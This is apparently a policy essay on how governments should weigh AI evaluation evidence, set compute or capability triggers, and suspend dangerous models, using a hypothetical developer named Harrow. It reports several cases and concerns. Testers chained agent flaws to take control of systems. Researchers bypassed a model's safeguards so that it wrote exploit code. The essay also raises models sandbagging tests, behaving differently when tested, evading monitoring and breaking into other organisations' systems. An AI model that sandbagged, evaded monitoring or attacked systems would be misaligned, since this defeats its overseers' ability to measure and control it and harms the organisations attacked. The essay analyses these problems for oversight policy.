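An imperfect test can still find a real danger. In July 2025 the American centre examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The testers found two security flaws but at first thought attackers could not use them. They then combined the flaws with another attack and took control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session. This worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The working attack proved that the flaws were dangerous, but the testers would have given false reassurance if they had stopped at their first impression.

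The same asymmetry appears in the arithmetic. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, that its success rate on that range is at least 78%. If it had failed all twelve, its success rate could still have been as high as 22%. To show that the rate was below one in a thousand, AISI would have needed about 3,000 failures in a row. At $168 a run, that would cost about $500,000 for one version of one model attacking one network. The calculation also assumes that the model did not deliberately underperform.

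A finding of danger can be wrong too. The router error in Zero Energy gave the models a head start, and a developer facing a penalty would certainly point this out. AISI intends to correct the error and test the models from both outside and inside the network. A regulator could issue a warning based on the first result, but should normally wait for the corrected test before imposing a heavy fine. A finding of danger is also weaker evidence of what a model would do than of what it can do. A model that breaks into a simulated plant has shown that it can, but not that it would break into a real one unprompted.

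### The powers that follow

A law could let the institute declare that it has found a danger and require the regulator to respond by a deadline. It should not let the institute certify that a model is safe, which the British institute has declined to do since 2023. The evidence since then supports its caution. The law could also forbid Harrow from advertising that its model had "passed" a government test, since customers would probably read this as official approval.

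Harrow, not the institute, should have to make the case that its model is safe. Under pre-release approval, the company would submit its argument, the institute would look for the weakest part and test it, and the regulator would decide whether the argument was still strong enough to justify release. If the institute found no flaws, that would be some evidence of safety, and how much would depend on how thoroughly it had looked. The institute would therefore need the power to choose its own tests, use the model with its safeguards off and examine the exact version that Harrow planned to sell.

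No company can prove its model harmless, and the law should not ask for such proof. Developers could also object that tests which count mainly against them give them little reason to cooperate. Harrow could make a narrower claim, for example that it will sell the model only to vetted water companies, monitor how they use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The forty-hour trial could support that claim much better than it could support a claim about millions of anonymous users. Harrow could not make the narrower claim if it published the weights, because it could not monitor the users or recall the copies.

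Favourable results should also expire. AISI reports that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete has been doubling every few months, and the Cooling Tower result changed with one new version. A finding that Harrow's model could not do something should expire whenever Harrow significantly changes the model or lets it use much more computing power per task.

### What better measurement would change

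A regulator would have more reason to trust the institute's tests if its predictions had been accurate across several generations of models. To build that record, the institute could publish what it expects a model to do before each test, then compare its conclusions with real incidents after release. AISI's forecast for Zero Energy was wrong, but the public knows this only because AISI disclosed it.

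Testers also need to know whether a failure reflects the model's limits or weaknesses in their testing. They could keep increasing the computing power used in a test until the model stopped succeeding more often. They could also run blind trials in which one team trains some models to hide an ability and another team tries to find it without knowing which models those are. AISI has already used an exercise like this to compare ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance. If independent teams repeatedly found nearly all the abilities hidden in the strongest models, a model's failure to attack a simulated plant would become fairly good evidence that it could not carry out the attack.

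Conduct will be harder to measure. Researchers would have to compare what a model does in tests with what it does in similar, closely monitored work for real customers. If the rates of bad behaviour matched even in models that often recognise tests, good behaviour in tests would be much stronger evidence than it is now. Ranges defended by people would separately show how often a human team catches the model in time.

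A legislature could let the regulator set published rules for how much a favourable test counts, and require it to review those rules each year against the institute's record of predictions. The legislature would then not have to guess when any of this will happen.

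## When should government act before the evidence is settled?

Harrow's release is sixty days away, but the measurements that would show whether its safeguards will hold may take years to develop, so someone has to decide what to do with the existing evidence.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may impose rules that prove useless and are hard to remove, but one that waits for firm proof may be unprepared when serious harm comes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, a scientific review that more than 30 countries support.

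### How much evidence should a government demand?

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof can lead governments to neglect real dangers. The paper describes how tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research. AI companies produce much of the evidence and choose what to publish, so a danger may look unproven only because nobody outside has been able to study it. In Harrow's case, only the company's own staff could prove the danger.

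Casper and his co-authors conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence. Their list of 15 measures includes national AI governance institutes, registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

Rishi Bommasani and his co-authors are more hopeful about evidence-based policy, but *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) recommends many of the same measures: incentives to test models before release, more disclosure by developers, legal protection for outside researchers who probe models in good faith, and monitoring of harm after release. The two groups disagree mostly about which mistake to guard against. Casper's group fears that companies will use uncertainty as a reason for delay, while Bommasani's wants to keep policy from getting ahead of the evidence.

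Reporting and testing duties avoid much of the dilemma, because they impose little burden and are useful whether or not the danger turns out to be real. But they do not settle whether a minister should let Harrow release its model in sixty days. They may also become less informative over time if models increasingly adjust their behaviour to tests, as Rost argues.

### A calculation for Harrow's model

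A simple rule is to act when the expected harm that an action would prevent is greater than the action's cost:

probability of the harm × size of the harm × share of it the action would prevent > cost of acting

Suppose the regulator is considering a 90-day delay, during which Harrow would repair its safeguards. The delay would cost $300 million in lost sales and lost benefits to customers, and would prevent half of the harm from attacks on water plants. The harm includes deaths and injuries, at the money values that governments use for other safety rules. All of these figures are invented. Dividing the cost by the harm prevented gives the probability above which the delay is worthwhile:

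| Harm without the delay | Harm the delay would prevent | Probability needed to justify it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 billion | $0.5 billion | 60% |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | 3% |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | 0.3% |

A single standard of proof for all AI risks makes little sense, because a larger potential harm justifies delaying a release at a lower probability. The regulator should think a $1 billion disaster more likely than not before delaying a release, but a one-in-thirty chance of a $20 billion disaster is enough.

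A cheap measure needs less evidence than an expensive one, even if it prevents much less harm. A reporting duty that cost Harrow $3 million and prevented only 5% of a $20 billion harm would be justified if the harm had a 0.3% chance of happening, a tenth of the probability needed to justify the delay.

The third term in the rule, effectiveness, depends partly on what rival companies release. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, attackers will use that one, and delaying Harrow might prevent 5% of the harm instead of half. For a $20 billion harm, the probability needed to justify the delay would then rise from 3% to 30%. Officials who want to delay one company's model therefore need to know what other companies' models can do.

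One estimate suggests that officials should not automatically assume that delaying a release would let China catch up, which is another objection that opponents of delay often raise. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Nobody has tried this, and the estimate does not cover stolen models.

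Officials could also abuse this calculation. By imagining a $200 trillion catastrophe, an official could justify the same delay at a probability of three in a million, and nobody can estimate such probabilities. One protection is to require a demonstration of how the harm could happen, such as the attack that Harrow's engineers watched. Another is to count the harm that delay could cause. For example, water companies might have used Harrow's model to find and repair flaws in their own software.

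### When waiting is worth it

Suppose the harm would be $20 billion and the regulator puts its probability at 10%. Ordering the delay now would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm at a cost of $300 million, a net gain of $700 million. But suppose a two-week test could show for certain whether the danger is real. The model is not due out for sixty days, so waiting for the result would cost almost nothing.

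If the regulator waits for the test, there is a 90% chance that the model will pass and the $300 million cost of the delay will be avoided. In the other 10% of cases, the regulator orders the delay, which costs $300 million and prevents $10 billion of harm. The expected gain from waiting is therefore $970 million. Acting at once is also worthwhile, but its expected gain is $270 million lower.

Waiting for the test result is riskier if the model is already on sale, because some of the harm could happen during the test. On these figures, waiting is still better if less than 27% of the preventable harm would happen in those two weeks. Waiting is much worse if Harrow is about to publish the model's weights, because nobody could recall them after a bad result.

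Whether to wait also depends on how good the test is. If the test misses a dangerous model half the time, a clean result lowers the probability of danger only from 10% to about 5%. That is still above the 3% that justifies the delay, so the regulator would order the delay whatever the test found and has no reason to wait for the result. Officials should postpone a decision only if they can name a result that would change it.

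Waiting can have effects that governments cannot reverse. Barnett rates at least 14 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued progress in training methods almost impossible to undo. He adds that governments may not recognise the point of no return. His argument supports cheap steps now, such as tracking large stocks of AI chips, that keep stronger ones possible. It gives less support to expensive restrictions on a model if officials could still withdraw that model later.

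### Two ways the law can go out of date

A rule that fits the evidence when a legislature passes it can be out of date within months. The two main bills in Congress are vulnerable to this in different ways.

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on private verifiers, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can work out before training, without testing the model, whether it will cross one. But on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less compute than that. According to a passage that backslashN (2026) quotes in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, some of these models had advanced the frontier and many used "considerably less".

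The bill counts later stages of training as well as the first run, but backslashN reports that Anthropic's figure does too. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded the threshold. If so, Anthropic would be a frontier developer under the bill, but it would not have to publish a report or follow a risk framework for its smaller models. If Harrow had trained its only model with 6 × 10^25 operations, it would have no duties to the government under the bill, no matter how capable the model was of attacking water plants.

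The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives directs the under secretary for AI security to set the threshold at the level that best captures dangerous models, taking account of more efficient training. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill only allows the under secretary to raise it, so lowering it would take another Act of Congress.

H.R. 9363, the bill for the Commerce Department's AI centre, sets no fixed threshold, but the centre would start late because it would have 180 days just to define the systems it covers. If that period had begun on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5, the definition would have been due on 6 December. Between those dates, the government forced Fable 5 off the market and then let it return, models from three developers turned out to have broken into other organisations' systems, and a new OpenAI model beat Britain's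 hardest cyber range.

After that slow start, the centre's director could change the definition at any time. The FRONTIER Act's definition would be ready on the first day but would fit less well every year. A better bill would start with a temporary definition and let officials replace it.

### What should replace a fixed threshold?

The simplest fix is to lower the training-compute threshold. Anthropic supported 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it backed California's law, but since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

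A tenfold cut would not last long. At the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would need fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years. At the fastest rate, this would take less than seven months.

A capability trigger would apply the rules based on what a model can do, however the developer trained it. Choosing what to measure is difficult. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Under his proposal, companies would agree on common limits and not pass one until they had reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

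Pretraining loss reveals changes in the pace of AI development that a fixed review schedule would miss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A legislature that had used the earlier years to decide how often to review its rules would have badly underestimated the pace of change in 2026. The acceleration may be partly an artefact, since OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of data, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

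But loss ignores everything a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and carry out tasks. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives some of the figures Kaplan used to show this. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
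|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable model of the four. Kaplan also warned that developers would learn to manipulate the measure and that limiting only the first stage could push them to rely more on the second, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Mowshowitz adds that companies divide text into units differently and train on different data, so their losses are hard to compare.

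Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability scores after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The combination would be harder to game but more complicated to put into law. Testers would also need access to the model, and they cannot know which models to test until they have some reason to look.

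A legislature could avoid this problem by using two triggers. A low compute threshold, such as 10^25 operations, would require a developer to notify the institute and let it test the model. Expensive duties, such as Harrow's forty-hour trial, would apply only to models that showed a dangerous ability. If the threshold were too low, developers would face some paperwork and a test, instead of a licence requirement or a delay.

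Officials would still have to update both triggers. The EU AI Act already lets officials make this kind of update. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, but the European Commission can change that threshold and can also designate a model below it on the basis of the model's capabilities. Officials could use such a power against a company they disliked, so a law could require them to publish their reasons and make any change expire after six months unless the legislature approved it.

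Review dates are weaker, because they require someone to look at a rule but not to fix it. The FRONTIER Act would have the under secretary review the thresholds every two years. Even at the slowest estimated rate of progress, the computation needed for a given ability would fall ninefold between reviews. Review dates suit institutions better than technical numbers. H.R. 9363's five-year expiry, for example, would make Congress consider whether the centre was worth keeping.

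The fourth remedy is an if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky described in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model gains a specified dangerous ability, development or release must wait until specified protections are in place. One example is the rule that a model must pass a forty-hour trial if it completes more than two of ten simulated attacks. People who disagree about whether a danger is near can still agree on what to do if it arrives, and can do so before a particular company's money is at stake.

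Companies already make such commitments, but they also judge whether they have met them. In late November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to extend the pause if security had not improved enough by January. Nobody outside the company can enforce that promise. Amodei argued that only a law would make every developer comply.

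An if-then rule also fails if nobody foresaw the ability, or if the required protection does not exist. Anthropic has said it is probably impossible to make any model immune to attempts to get around its safeguards, so a rule that demanded immunity would amount to a ban. Governments will sometimes face a danger that no trigger covers, so they need the power to stop a model quickly.

### How Washington stopped two models in June 2026

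The American government used such a power for the first time in June, without a law written for it. Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model with added cybersecurity safeguards, on 9 June. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested the model beforehand and approved its release.

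Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop exporting Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, and to deny both to all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it withdrew the models from everyone, which Lawfare described as in effect a "global kill switch".

The letter relied on two provisions, as Mayer Brown (2026) explains. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports for military intelligence. According to Lawfare, export control law offered a plausible basis because it counts as an export any transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Other experts doubted that the law applied, because customers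 use these models remotely and export rules do not generally control remote access.

According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the order was also broader than the military-intelligence regulation. The order covered every foreign national, while the regulation covers only users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia. The letter did not describe what military intelligence agencies might do with the models.

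Although the letter was about foreign spies, the evidence was that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic said officials had described this to it only verbally, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. The letter itself gave the company little idea of what it had to repair.

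The government and Anthropic then spent about two weeks investigating. They found that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model they tried could reproduce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The suspension was probably not very effective, since an attacker could have used another model for the same work. Officials may not have known this on 12 June, but they could have tried the same requests on other models before acting, or in the first few days of a short hold.

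The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique "in over 99% of cases", as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The filter also rejects more programming requests that are harmless. Anthropic promised the government early access to models with new security-sensitive abilities and faster warnings about ways to bypass their safeguards. Mythos 5 came back only for American organisations that the government had approved.

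The order's influence went beyond Anthropic. In late June OpenAI agreed to the administration's request to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). A company that has just seen a rival lose its main products overnight may treat a request as an order, but a request leaves it with no formal decision to appeal.

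The episode shows that a government can act within days, and the new filter may have made Fable 5 safer. But the administration had already fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so many people suspected a political motive. Clear legal grounds and published evidence would have helped to address this suspicion. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

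### An order from a minister or from a judge?

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would both replace improvised orders with a written procedure. They differ mainly on who decides.

| | June 2026 order | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Legal basis | Export controls | New emergency power | New court power |
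| Evidence | A letter with no technical details, by Anthropic's account | A preliminary determination, then a written finding with facts and reasons | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Duration | 18 days, with no end date at the start | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit reported |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would start with a provisional order against Harrow. Before issuing it, the secretary would normally give Harrow notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would take effect as soon as Harrow received it, and would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Violating the order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

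Harrow would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have another 30 to decide. The secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. To keep the model off the market after day 45, the secretary would need to issue a final order with a written finding. The secretary must lift an order once the danger has passed, and must send every order to Congress within three days.

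These protections are much better than those Anthropic had in June. Their weak point is that the official who issues the order also decides the appeal or picks the person who hears it. Before a final order, a court could hear a claim that the law was unconstitutional but could not review the evidence. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have begun and ended before any judge reviewed the evidence.

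The trigger is also easier to meet than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster does not have to be close. The secretary could probably act against Harrow's model under this definition. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, so Congress should specify whether the disaster itself must be close.

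Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, DC, before it could suspend a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one, according to CNA. The department would probably have struggled to get an order in June, when its evidence was a bypass that found flaws other models could also find. The draft also covers only dangers from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so a model that helped somebody make nerve gas would apparently not qualify. The FRONTIER Act covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well.

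A judge can act quickly in an emergency, but few judges could tell whether a simulated attack on a water plant was realistic. They would need the institute's help, and some of the evidence might be classified. In November Amodei went further than his company's draft by proposing that a regulator should be able to ban the release of a model that tests show to be too dangerous, according to UA.News.

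Both bills try to prevent a repeat of the June action by making their own procedure the only route, but the FRONTIER Act leaves two gaps. First, the restriction applies only to federal action taken substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, the danger of foreign military use, and a future secretary could do the same. Second, the emergency power covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the secretary could not use it against most of the Claude models released in 2026. If a smaller model were dangerous, officials might turn to export controls again.

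The law could combine the two approaches. The secretary could order a hold of up to ten days based on a short written statement, and only a judge could extend it. A ten-day hold would cost Harrow about a ninth as much as a ninety-day one, so weaker evidence can justify it, as long as officials use the time for a test that could change the decision. The institute would run that test and give the results to the secretary, Harrow and the judge. The emergency power should cover any model that showed the dangerous ability, regardless of the resources used to train it.

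### How high should the trigger be?

Much of the disagreement about the trigger is about facts that governments could collect. The institute could start by working out which frontier models of the past two years a proposed trigger would have stopped, then compare that list with what happened after each release. Because catastrophes are too rare to count, it could count near misses, which are more common, and start with the break-ins of 2026. If the trigger would have stopped a dozen models that caused no trouble and missed the ones that broke into other companies, it is measuring the wrong thing.

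The institute's published predictions should also include the chance of a serious incident within a year of each release. If incidents followed about one in ten of its 10% warnings, ministers could reasonably act on a 10% warning about Harrow. If incidents followed only one in a hundred, ministers should demand more evidence before ordering an expensive delay.

Before the government suspends a model, testers could estimate how much harm the suspension would prevent by giving the same dangerous task to rival and downloadable models. This might take only a few days. To help estimate the harm a suspension causes, a law could require the developer and the government to publish an account after each one, covering lost sales, disrupted customers and any defensive work that stopped. The first figures could come from Anthropic's 18 days offline.

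Even with good figures, people would disagree about how much certain loss the public should accept to avoid an unlikely disaster, and ministers would have to answer for that choice. Evidence could still narrow the disagreement. If most suspended models turned out to add little to what anyone could already download, the threshold for long suspensions should rise. It should fall if models below it kept producing serious near misses.
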